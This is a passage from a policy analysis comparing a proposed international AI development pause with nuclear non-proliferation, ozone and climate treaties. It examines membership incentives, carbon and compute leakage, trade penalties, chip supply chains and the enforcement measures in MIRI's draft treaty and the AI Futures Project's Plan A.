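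Countries outside the treaty also helped one another, and some members, to pursue the bomb. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working in the Netherlands, took designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He used them in Pakistan's weapons programme and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. One capable hold-out had thus made the bomb easier to get for three countries that were members when the sales began.

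NPT membership has become less reassuring in recent years. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the document no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, but the sites were under safeguards, and Israel had never joined the treaty. Governments deciding whether to open their data centres to inspectors would probably remember the attacks.

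### Supplier cartels and Resolution 1540

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The NPT already allowed members to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state, whether or not it had joined, only if the material involved was under IAEA safeguards. But a state outside the treaty could accept inspectors at the reactor it had bought and run another without inspections.

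The main nuclear exporters met in London in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on a list of sensitive goods and conditions for selling them, and each applies these through its own export laws. The group has no treaty, which made it easier to include France, an important supplier that was still outside the NPT. In 1992 the group closed most of the gap in the NPT's rule by refusing major nuclear sales to a non-nuclear state unless the IAEA could inspect all its nuclear activities.

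The Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls depended on which suppliers belonged, and China, which had helped Pakistan's weapons programme, did not join until 2004. The group also made an exception for India, a big customer. In 2008, at American urging, it allowed nuclear trade with India, which opened more of its civilian reactors to inspection but kept its weapons. India had by then stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for 40 years, and it got the trade without giving up the bomb. That is an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes to make staying out of an AI pause unprofitable.

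Export rules among governments also did little about private smugglers like Khan's network. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and that April the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) required every country to work to stop such trade. The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it issue binding orders, so the resolution applies to India, Israel and Pakistan as well as to NPT members.

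Every state must refuse support to non-state actors seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and must pass and enforce laws against their efforts. It must also account for and guard sensitive materials, police its borders, and control exports, goods passing through its ports and the financing of such trade. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, notes that only these duties, set out in the first three paragraphs, are legally binding. The other paragraphs, including an invitation to help states that lack the laws or money to comply, carry only political weight.

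A few governments negotiated the resolution among themselves. According to SIPRI's *Appendix 11A*, when other governments had a chance to speak, most agreed that the subject was important, but most also had reservations about the Council making general laws for all UN members.

A similar resolution on AI could require Vanuatu to outlaw private training runs and the resale of chips, even if Vanuatu had signed no treaty. But Resolution 1540 leaves rights and duties under the NPT unchanged. It also defines a non-state actor as someone who is not acting under a state's lawful authority, so it does not ban a government's own weapons programme. An AI resolution with the same definition would bind a start-up in Abu Dhabi but not a laboratory working for the Emirati government. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto the resolution, so the United States, China, Russia,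 Britain and France would all have to accept it.

### How far chips resemble uranium

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), one of the pause proposals with a FLOP limit, lists the NPT and the IAEA among the clearest models for governing advanced AI. The main similarity is that both technologies need an input that is hard to make. Uranium ore is common, but turning it into bomb material takes an enrichment plant, or a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium. Advanced AI chips come from an even narrower supply chain. North Korea built its own plutonium reactor despite being poor and isolated, whereas China is still struggling to replace foreign AI chips. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, while plutonium remains usable for a very long time.

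A supplier cartel for chips already exists in a rough form. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats the American export controls of October 2022 as the start of this cartel, and proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would deny the most advanced chips to countries that don't join.

AI development is harder to inspect than nuclear work. Large data centres are visible, as reactors are, but chips give off no radiation. IAEA inspectors can wipe a surface and find particles of enriched uranium long after the work has stopped, whereas a chip carries no such trace of a training run that finished last month. Hatz cites Baker's more hopeful view that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments focused on hardware and developed the methods in advance.

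Civilian use is also easier to tell apart from forbidden use with uranium than with AI chips. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 per cent or less, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent, so inspectors can measure how close a country's material is to weapons grade. An H100 chip can switch from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model within a day. Chips are also far more numerous than reactors. The world has roughly 440 power reactors, in about 30 countries, but AI chips equivalent to perhaps 20 million H100s.

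The NPT let countries keep nuclear electricity if they gave up the bomb, and few of them had much commercial use for a nuclear explosion. An AI pause would let countries keep today's AI but deny them the next generation, which might be worth a great deal to their economies. Offering peaceful benefits in return would therefore probably persuade fewer governments to join than it did in 1968.

Software has no good nuclear parallel. Khan could copy centrifuge drawings, but his customers still had to build the centrifuges and run them for years. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling compute, think this limits the comparison with uranium, because copied weights can get around hardware controls.

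Governments also have less time to build a regime for AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps, while AI is improving quickly. Governments in the 1960s also had Hiroshima to convince them of the danger, and nothing comparable has happened with AI.

The biggest difference between nuclear treaties and an AI pause is how much failure the world can survive. Since 1970, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built their first nuclear weapons. That is one new nuclear state every 14 years, or a yearly rate of about 7 per cent. At that rate, the outsider-risk formula gives a 51 per cent chance of at least one new nuclear state in any ten-year period. This is a good record for arms control, because other countries' weapons can deter a new nuclear state from using its own. The annotations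 to the model treaty compare even one superintelligence built outside the agreement to a mass thermonuclear exchange. If that comparison is right, a pause with the NPT's record would have only about an even chance of lasting ten years.

The rate may not carry over to AI. A government that builds a bomb expects to control it, but one that believed the warnings about superintelligence would fear its own project, which could make hold-outs rarer. On the other hand, a company could start an AI project for profit, and nobody built a nuclear weapon for that reason.

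### Whether cheating pays

R Street argues that two non-nuclear treaties held back the countries that complied and gave an advantage to those that didn't. Japan openly left the Washington Naval Treaty and ignored its limits, after the other members had spent years designing their fleets around them. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention but cheated in secret, and South Africa and Iraq also had secret programmes. R Street expects the same from an AI treaty, because it thinks inspectors couldn't tell a compliant research programme from one that broke the rules.

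The naval example is only weak evidence that leaving a treaty gives a country a lasting advantage. Japan had a strong position in the Pacific when the war there began in 1941, but between the lapse of the treaty's limits and 1944, the United States completed ten new battleships and Japan only two. Finke considers the treaty a relative success. A country that leaves keeps its advantage only if the others can't catch up in time. In AI they might not be able to, if the first superintelligence decided the contest.

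Secret Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention is the more serious precedent, but that treaty had no inspectors. Its members later tried to negotiate a monitoring system, until the United States abandoned the talks in 2001. The weapons were also dangerous to their makers. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. START, which had detailed inspections, is a better guide to what a pause treaty could achieve, at least for large data centres.

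Scher and colleagues concede that their chip tracking and inspections, which are meant to uncover secret projects, would not stop a country from breaking the rules openly. They rely on export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, stronger action to deal with open violations. They also admit that keeping AI chips would let a violator move quickly. If the members dismantled their chips and factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. But keeping the chips would also let honest members restart quickly, which the treaty-bound navies of 1936 could not do.

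Inspections can miss secret work inside a member country. Iraq was an NPT member with IAEA inspectors in the country, yet it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme until the Gulf War of 1991. The inspectors mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared. An extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, has since given the IAEA wider powers, but it is voluntary, and Perkovich and Choubey reported in 2010 that Brazil, South Africa and Egypt opposed making it universal. R Street's objection remains strong for research that needs few chips.

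### Countries with no nuclear industry

Most NPT members had no nuclear industry when they joined, and many still have none. Vanuatu, for example, joined in 1995. Such countries gave up very little, because they couldn't have built a bomb anyway. Membership also brought them few obligations, because a special protocol suspends most of the usual inspection duties in roughly a hundred countries with little or no nuclear material.

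They gained benefits in return, including technical help in areas such as cancer treatment and agriculture, and a promise from their neighbours not to build the bomb. Reputation probably mattered as well. Brookings names Brazil, Argentina, Sweden, Egypt, Taiwan and South Korea as having considered the bomb and rejected it, and thinks good standing in the world was an important reason for many of them. A country with no weapons programme could have the same standing while giving up almost nothing.

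It is hard to show that joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) stopped any country from building a bomb. Countries that don't want nuclear weapons, or can't build them, are the most likely to sign, so the long list of members without bombs is weak evidence that the treaty prevented any. This pattern is even clearer in the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons outright. Finke counts 95 signatories, none of which has nuclear weapons.

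The number of states without nuclear weapons did matter to the NPT's survival. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of its members had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. The great majority of them had no nuclear weapons, and if most of these states had lost patience with the slow pace of disarmament, they could have insisted on a shorter extension.

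A few countries with little or no nuclear industry mattered more directly. Much of the uranium for the first American bombs came from a mine in the Belgian Congo. Syria, an NPT member with one tiny research reactor, secretly built a much larger one with North Korean help, which Israeli aircraft destroyed in 2007.

Khan's network ordered centrifuge parts for Libya from a factory in Malaysia and shipped them through Dubai. The factory's owners said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates were both NPT members, but neither had a comprehensive law to control this kind of trade. The Emirates passed one in 2007 and Malaysia in 2010, years after Resolution 1540 required them to.

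## What the ozone and climate treaties show about membership

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has slightly more members than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Every UN member state belongs to it, including India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. Climate treaties have had more trouble combining wide membership with strict rules. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for only some of its members, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 attracted nearly every country by letting each government choose its own target.

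### How the Montreal Protocol reached every country

The Montreal Protocol at first dealt mainly with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and cleaning solvents. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. It originally required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Members soon agreed on deeper cuts, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996.

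Countries that stayed out of the ozone treaty faced a trade ban. The original text, in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, gave members one year to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties. The amended version also bans exports to non-parties, from 1993 for the first group of chemicals. Members had to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those too. They also considered banning products made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible.

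Two further clauses made the ban more flexible. If the members agree, a non-party that fully obeys the limits and reports its data can trade like a member. Membership is also decided separately for each chemical, so a country that has accepted the limits on CFCs but not those on a newer chemical is a non-party only for the newer one.

UNEP's *Article 5* allowed a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person to delay the cuts by ten years, as long as it stayed below that level. This limit was generous for big countries. China and India together had about 1.9 billion people, so they could have used some 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the world used in 1986.

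Neither China nor India signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and both wanted help to pay for the switch away from ozone-depleting chemicals. In June 1990 the protocol's members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, plus $80 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The Fund's budget for 2024–26 is $965 million, and rich countries have pledged about $5 billion in total since it began.

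The treaty makes poor countries' duties depend on this help. A government that can't meet its targets because the money or technology hasn't arrived can notify the secretariat, and the other members may not start proceedings against it until they have met to discuss the problem. Membership became universal in September 2009, when Timor-Leste joined.

### Trade bans, money and cheap substitutes

Rich countries had good reasons to cut CFCs even without a trade ban. American officials calculated in the 1980s that the cuts would be well worth the cost to the United States even if it acted alone, mainly because fewer people would get skin cancer. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected to sell the replacements. Some electronics firms found that cleaning circuit boards with water was cheaper than using CFCs.

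Substitutes explain less about why poorer countries joined, because many cost more than CFCs at first and Western companies held the patents. When China and India joined suggests that money mattered a great deal to them. South Korea is a better test of the trade ban, because it agreed not to draw on the Fund. It exported refrigerators, cars and electronics, and it joined in 1992, a year before members had to stop importing products that contained CFCs. Taiwan couldn't join, but it followed the rich countries' timetable, partly to protect its exports.

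Members rarely had to use the trade ban, so its effect is hard to measure. Most plausibly, substitutes made deep cuts affordable, while the trade ban and the Fund brought in countries that would otherwise have waited. Nordhaus (2015) draws a similar lesson from Barrett's survey of environmental treaties in *Climate Clubs*. Very few treaties got countries to do much more than they would have done alone, and those that did included penalties outside the treaty's own subject, such as trade restrictions.

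### Refusing chips as members refused CFCs

A ban on selling AI chips to non-parties could work better than the ban on CFC exports did. CFCs are fairly simple to make, and India, China and South Korea all had their own factories, whereas the supply chain for advanced AI chips has a few chokepoints. The ban would still do little about chips that non-parties already had.

The ban on imports would be harder to copy in an AI treaty. South Korea feared losing customers for its refrigerators, and customs officers could check whether a refrigerator contained CFCs. But a product designed by a forbidden AI system, like the cleaned circuit board, may show no sign of how it was made. Members could still refuse to buy access to the system itself, which would matter to a company that needed those customers.

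The clause on compliant non-parties could let Taiwan's factories stay in the chip trade if inspectors confirmed that they followed the rules, and nobody would have to settle whether Taiwan is a state. It could also help governments that accept the limits but can't get their parliaments to ratify a treaty.

A grace period would be much riskier in an AI treaty than it was for CFCs. Ten more years of CFC use in poor countries delayed the ozone layer's recovery, but scientists still expect it to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica. One dangerous training run during a grace period could defeat the purpose of a pause. A treaty could give poor countries longer to set up chip registers and train inspectors, but its ban on AI training runs would have to apply to them from the start.

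Scientists can also detect cheating on the ozone treaty by sampling the air, which they cannot do for illegal AI training. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although production should have ended by 2010. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted.

The largest difference between the ozone treaty and an AI pause is that AI companies would have no substitute for what they gave up. DuPont replaced one product with another that did the same job. Under a pause, AI companies could keep selling their existing models and might build specialised systems for tasks such as drug design, but neither would replace the more capable general models that their investors are paying for. A method for building those models safely would be a real substitute, and finding one is a large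 part of the purpose of a pause. Until one is found, governments would be asking companies and other countries to sacrifice much more than the ozone treaty did.

### Kyoto, Paris and the cost of wide membership

The Kyoto Protocol had about 190 members, but only 37 industrialised countries and the European Community had binding targets. The targets required them to cut emissions to an average of 5 per cent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. China and India joined without binding targets, and the United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The protocol therefore did not limit emissions from the United States or China, which together produced about two-fifths of the world's carbon dioxide when it took effect in 2005.

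Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in 2012, when it was on course to miss its target badly. Japan and Russia stayed but refused new targets for the following years. A member that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall later, plus 30 per cent, but it could escape this by leaving or by not accepting another target. Nordhaus told an audience in Austria that "there were no penalties for dropping out", according to IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014).

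The Paris Agreement dropped the division between bound and unbound members. Every member must submit a new target every five years, but it decides how ambitious the target is and faces no penalty for missing it. Almost every country joined. The United States left in 2020, came back in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The Niskanen Center, an American think tank, noted during the first withdrawal that leaving had no contractual consequences.

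| Treaty | Membership | Binding limits for | Required cuts | Penalty for staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | Every UN member | Everyone, with poor countries later | Almost complete phase-out | Trade ban |
| Kyoto | Almost every country except the United States | 37 industrialised countries and the European Community | About 5% on average | None |
| Paris | Almost every country | Nobody | Each country decides | None |

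Without outside penalties, treaties tend to be "small or shallow", as Nordhaus puts it. He shows why with a simple model in which countries differ only in size. A government that considers only its own people will set a carbon price (a charge per tonne of carbon dioxide) equal to its country's share of the worldwide damage from each tonne. With ten equal countries, each chooses a tenth of the price that would be best for all of them together. With the actual sizes of the world's economies, the average price is about 12 per cent of the best one.

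Cooperation without penalties helps only a little in this model. The ten countries form five pairs, and each pair doubles its price, which raises the world price to a fifth of the best level. A larger group would have to set a higher price, so each member could save more by leaving. Barrett's coalition model gives a similar result.

An AI pause modelled on the Paris Agreement, with each country setting its own limit, would be close to useless, because the benefit of restraint depends more on the least restrained country in AI than it does in emissions. If most governments capped training runs at 10^24 FLOP and one chose 10^28, the danger would depend largely on the highest cap.

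Binding only some members, as Kyoto did, looks more promising because most countries have too few chips to need strict limits at first. But Kyoto's list of bound countries hardly changed, even though emissions from China, which was not on the list, nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012. A pause treaty would need a rule that automatically binds a country to the strict limits once it has a certain number of chips.

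### How much carbon leaks

Economists estimate carbon leakage, the climate version of the leakage rate defined earlier, either by simulating a policy in a model of the world economy or by looking for changes in trade and investment after a real policy began. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews both kinds of study for schemes that cap emissions and let companies trade permits.

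The simulations gave leakage rates from −8 to 90 per cent, with an average of 27 per cent. The rate fell by about 5 percentage points for every extra 10 per cent of the world's emissions that a scheme covered. Which countries join can matter even more than this average effect suggests. In one simulation that Chen and colleagues describe, leakage through lost competitiveness fell from 28 to 3 per cent when China joined the EU's climate efforts.

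Small countries acting alone can have high leakage. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) estimated a leakage rate of around 70 per cent for a carbon tax in Denmark alone. Much of this came from the EU's climate policies, which let other members emit more when Denmark emitted less.

Studies of real policies find less leakage. Chen and colleagues pooled three studies of trade in goods and found no significant leakage. *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) used trade data for 49 countries and 14 manufacturing sectors between 2000 and 2020. The median leakage rate was about 3 per cent. The average was higher, at 14 per cent, because small open economies and a few sectors, such as basic metals, had much higher rates.

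These low figures don't prove that strict policies cause little leakage. *Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026), from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, points out that carbon prices have mostly been low and that governments have protected exposed industries. The EU, for instance, gave its heavy industry many free emissions permits. A pause would forbid the activity outright, which is more like an extremely high carbon price with no exemptions.

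Investment also seems to move more readily than trade. Chen and colleagues found significant investment leakage in four studies of European and Chinese companies. In China it appeared within about four years, at an average carbon price of only $5 per tonne. AI investors might react even faster, because a data centre can serve customers anywhere without shipping goods.

### The EU's border charge

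The EU addresses leakage with its carbon border adjustment mechanism, which took full legal effect in January 2026. Importers of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity must pay for the emissions from making them, at roughly the price that European producers pay. They can deduct any carbon price already paid abroad. Suppose making a tonne of steel causes two tonnes of emissions, the EU price is €80 per tonne of emissions and the exporting country charges €20. Once the charge is fully phased in in 2034, the importer would owe 2 × (80 − 20) = €120.

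The deduction gives other governments a reason to tax carbon themselves, since they can keep money that would otherwise go to the EU. Detailed rules followed in November 2026 and explicitly recognise Turkey's new permit scheme (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). The European Commission's *Application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) counts 80 carbon-pricing schemes worldwide, covering 28 per cent of emissions, and gives the border charge some of the credit. However, the Commission is judging its own policy, and many of these schemes are older than the charge.

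Companies can avoid the EU's carbon border levy on steel by importing products made of steel instead. EU negotiators therefore agreed on 1 December 2026 to extend the levy to 417 such products from 2028, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) says this will raise the value of imports covered from €111 billion to €265 billion a year.

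In the simulations that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges cut leakage by about 8 percentage points but didn't eliminate it. Real-world evidence is still scarce, because importers won't make their first payments under the EU's charge until 2027. The charge also puts little pressure on most outsiders. The European Commission expects it to change the combined GDP of the least developed countries by less than 0.01 per cent by 2035.

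A similar charge on AI services would apply only to what outsiders sell to members. It might discourage a start-up in Abu Dhabi that hoped for European customers, if someone could establish how much compute had gone into its model. A government that kept its model for its own army or intelligence service would not have to pay it.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would adopt at least an agreed carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members, however clean the goods are. This tariff is meant to make countries join, whereas a border charge on the carbon in imports mainly protects the members' industries. Such a charge would barely affect coal power stations in the United States, for example, because the country exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity.

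To test the idea, Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and used each region's actual output, emissions and trade in 2011. He combined four carbon prices, from $12.50 to $100 per tonne, with 11 tariff rates, from zero to 10 per cent. For each of the 44 combinations, he used a computer to search for a stable club, one that no region or group of regions would gain by joining or leaving.

In one example, the carbon price is $25, the other rich countries have joined, and the United States is deciding what to do. The figures show its yearly gain or loss.

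| Tariff on non-members | If the United States joins | If it stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion | $7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4% | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | $44.1 billion |

Without a tariff, no region joined at any of the four prices. When Nordhaus started the simulation with the countries originally bound by Kyoto and no tariff, the group always broke up. At $25 per tonne, a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region, and at $50 it took about 5 per cent. At $100, even the highest tariff failed to attract every region, because joining had become much more expensive while the penalty for staying out had not.

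Nordhaus assumes that governments rewrite trade law to allow the tariffs and that outsiders don't retaliate. The second assumption looks optimistic, since China responded with tariffs of 125 per cent when the United States raised its tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent in April 2025. Nordhaus also left side payments out of his model because members could keep forming new majorities to divide the money differently. The ozone treaty's Fund limited this problem by paying only for the agreed extra costs of compliance.

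A more important omission for AI is that Nordhaus didn't model a threshold beyond which damage becomes catastrophic. He says such a threshold would raise different problems for treaty design. Superintelligence is one if those who fear it are right.

The size of the penalty is also a problem. In the example, the tariff costs the United States $15.6 billion a year if it stays out, about 0.1 per cent of its GDP in 2011. A government that expected AI to bring it decisive power would hardly notice. The earlier formula for breaking a pause can include a penalty *F* and the chance *s* that the project succeeds in building superintelligence at all. If the government pays the penalty either way and a failed project changes nothing else, staying out pays only when

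*p* < (*W* − *F*/*s*) ÷ (*W* + *D*)

Suppose the value of victory, *W*, is 100, the loss from disaster, *D*, is 900 and the penalty for staying out is 1. A government certain to succeed would stay out if it put *p*, the chance that a successful project ends in disaster, below 9.9 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty. If a lack of chips cut its chance of success to 2 per cent, the threshold would fall to 5 per cent. With a 1 per cent chance of success, it would never gain by staying out.

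A modest tariff could therefore work on countries that have little hope of building superintelligence, especially those that depend on trade. It would do little to persuade a country that has plenty of chips and is confident in its engineers. Finke adds that it is uncertain whether states with advanced AI would still gain much from trading with states without it. If not, a government that expected to build superintelligence would have even less reason to fear losing its trade.

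## How a coalition led by the United States and China would treat non-members

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would put much more pressure on non-members than a tariff would. Members would refuse to sell them chips, and could spy on them and, as a last resort, bomb their data centres.

### From refusing chips to destroying them

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, sets policy and can take a new step only if both agree. The Coalition Technical Body handles chip tracking, inspections and research rules, and either superpower can veto its decisions. The Council may invite other members to its discussions, but they have no vote unless it later admits them.

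| Measure against a non-party | Trigger | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| No sales of AI chips or chipmaking tools | Being outside the treaty | The technical body, subject to both vetoes |
| Import ban on its AI services | Being outside the treaty | Not specified, probably each member |
| Spying | None needed | Each member |
| Sanctions and visa bans | Refusing to join despite having many chips, or evidence of a superintelligence project | Not specified, probably each member |
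| Sabotage, seizure of chips, military strikes | Credible evidence of a superintelligence project, usually after milder measures have failed | Any single member, with a review by the Council afterwards |

The refusal to sell chips would apply from the start, however well a non-party behaves. The restrictions would also extend beyond AI chips. Members would need the technical body's permission to sell a non-party any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which factories have used since about 2011. Phones, laptops and many cars contain such chips. The technical body would presumably approve most of these sales, but the coalition could disrupt a country's whole economy by refusing them.

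A non-party could still rent AI chips in members' data centres, where inspectors would watch for forbidden training. This would help a country that wants AI for its banks or hospitals, but it would also weaken the main reward for joining. MIRI proposes offering new members the use of the coalition's computing clusters, and renters would get some of the same benefit without joining. Only members could own large numbers of AI chips with the coalition's approval. Poorer members would also get technical help and have part of their monitoring costs paid. MIRI does not specify how much computing power the coalition would share or what it would charge.

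The import ban is meant to protect companies that follow the rules. Without it, a company in a country outside the treaty could save money on safety and inspections and undercut its rivals in member countries. Those rivals might then press their own governments to stay out or leave.

Under MIRI's proposal, the coalition would first offer trade and technology to a non-member that holds many advanced chips. If the country still refused to join, members would turn to trade restrictions, sanctions and visa bans, which could begin before it had done anything dangerous. Members would also use these measures against a country that seemed to be working on superintelligence.

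Members would get most of their evidence of such work from intelligence services and from whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum. Inspectors could demand entry to a suspicious site in a member country within 24 hours, but they would have no right to enter one in a non-member country.

Article XII allows the most drastic measures, which it calls "protective actions". If a member has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence or is about to start, it may sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It should first try sanctions and appeal to the UN Security Council, unless there is no time. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member may not use it to take territory or overthrow a government. The member must also publish a statement explaining what it is attacking and when it will stop.

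The member does not need permission to act. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block any finding against itself.

The trigger is also lower than it sounds, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its training limits is aimed at superintelligence. It does this because inspectors can't prove what a developer wants to build. A non-party that trained a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be presumed to be pursuing superintelligence, even though anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, which took about twice as much. Bombing such a project would hardly be proportionate, but the attacker would initially decide whether it was.

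### Who controls the supply of chips

Denying chips to non-members is the most important of these measures, because a country without chips has little for anyone to sabotage. It works only if the coalition controls the chip supply. The approximate shares below are from 2025.

| Step | Main companies | Home country | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia, followed by other American firms | United States | Large majority |
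| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan | 90% |
| Building extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | 100% |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix | South Korea | 60% |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | Samsung and Micron | South Korea and United States | Nearly all the rest |

Most AI chips come from only two or three of TSMC's plants, according to Scher and colleagues. The three memory companies compete closely, so their market shares have probably shifted since 2025, but a newcomer would still find it very hard to replace all three.

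The United States and China don't control most of these steps. They would need the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan to give up profitable sales under rules that none of the three could vote on. The United States can put a lot of pressure on them. Since 2020 it has applied its export rules to some foreign chips made with American software or equipment, and nearly every advanced chip is made that way. ASML's machines also depend on a light source made in San Diego.

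For Taiwan, Scher and colleagues suggest copying a nuclear arrangement. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its reactors under a three-way agreement with the United States.

China's leverage is in raw materials. It refines around 90 per cent of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all the gallium, a metal used in some chips. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need licences to export goods containing even small amounts of its rare earths, then suspended the rule for a year after a deal with the United States. MIRI proposes restricting non-parties' access to raw materials as well, and China would be the obvious country to do this.

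China's own chip factories would be a bigger problem for the coalition if China stayed out, because it could then sell AI chips to any country that the others refused to supply. If Nvidia made 10 million H100-equivalents in 2026, Huawei could make nearly 400,000, or 4 per cent as many. A country that bought a tenth of Huawei's chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 73 days. Even a supplier with a small market share can matter because, as Scher and colleagues point out, the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

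How soon China could replace foreign technology is unclear. Its companies can't buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, so they make their best chips with older equipment, at higher cost. Chinese engineers reportedly finished a prototype of such a machine in early 2025 but had not made working chips with it by the end of that year. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called China "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under American licences. But the US government has reason to present its export controls as a success, and the weak orders may mean that Beijing wants companies to buy Chinese chips even if they are worse.

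Controls on factories can also fail when the customer lies. Outside analysts estimate that TSMC made at least two million processors that reached Huawei through an intermediary before TSMC stopped the shipments in 2024. The inspectors in MIRI's plan should be better than TSMC at catching such lies.

If China joined, its factories would face the same inspections as other members', but the treaty would preserve much of China's disadvantage in chipmaking. The draft restricts research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. Even between members, sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's consensus, so the United States could keep ASML's best machines out of China for as long as the treaty lasted. In exchange, China would get a veto over the coalition's decisions, and the United States would give up its lead in AI models, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Beijing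 might still see the treaty as a way to make its dependence on foreign chips permanent.

### Plan A and what it needs from other countries

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026, a detailed story about what the group thinks governments should do. The group does not present it as a forecast. In the story, the United States and China regulate AI together and delay superintelligence until 2040. Without government action, it would have arrived in 2030.

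MIRI wants to stop frontier development, possibly for decades, until researchers have solved the main safety problems. Plan A lets AI keep improving, but slowly enough for research on controlling it to stay ahead. Regulators hold back improvements in training methods, and most of the remaining progress comes from more computing power. The United States and China declare nearly all their chips and modify the hardware so that inspectors can see what it is doing. AI companies must open their research to inspection and publish their ideas, so that outsiders can judge whether a new system is safe.

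The deal begins with the United States and China, but it can't work with their chips alone. Plan A aims to cover about 99 per cent of the world's AI compute, and the two countries have received about 82 per cent of the compute added since 2022. Even if both declared every chip, roughly 94 per cent of the compute in other countries would also have to be declared to reach that target. Governments in Europe, the Gulf and Asia would therefore have to open most of their data centres to inspectors. Plan A also places some data centres in third countries, which gives a few of these governments a larger role.

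The remaining 1 per cent, roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents, could still be dangerous if one project had all of it, but much less so if it were spread among thousands of small owners.

Critics of Plan A disagree about what is missing. Friedman objected that inspections don't give Washington or Beijing a reason to stay in the deal. Others think the plan's biggest mistake is allowing open research. If somebody published a training method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, inspecting large data centres would no longer protect anyone. These critics would make it a crime to spread such findings, as governments have done with nuclear secrets, and would have American and Chinese officials watch each other's laboratories.

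The plan's proponents reply that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is and whether a company's safety claims are sound. One of them adds that if both governments learned of a very efficient method through these inspections, each could use it in secret. Others doubt that a dangerous method is likely to come from a small laboratory, because most improvements in training methods depend on large-scale experiments. Secrecy might also lead governments outside the deal to spend more on their own research. The proponents say they are still open to stricter limits on research if there is enough political support and someone finds a way to reduce these drawbacks.

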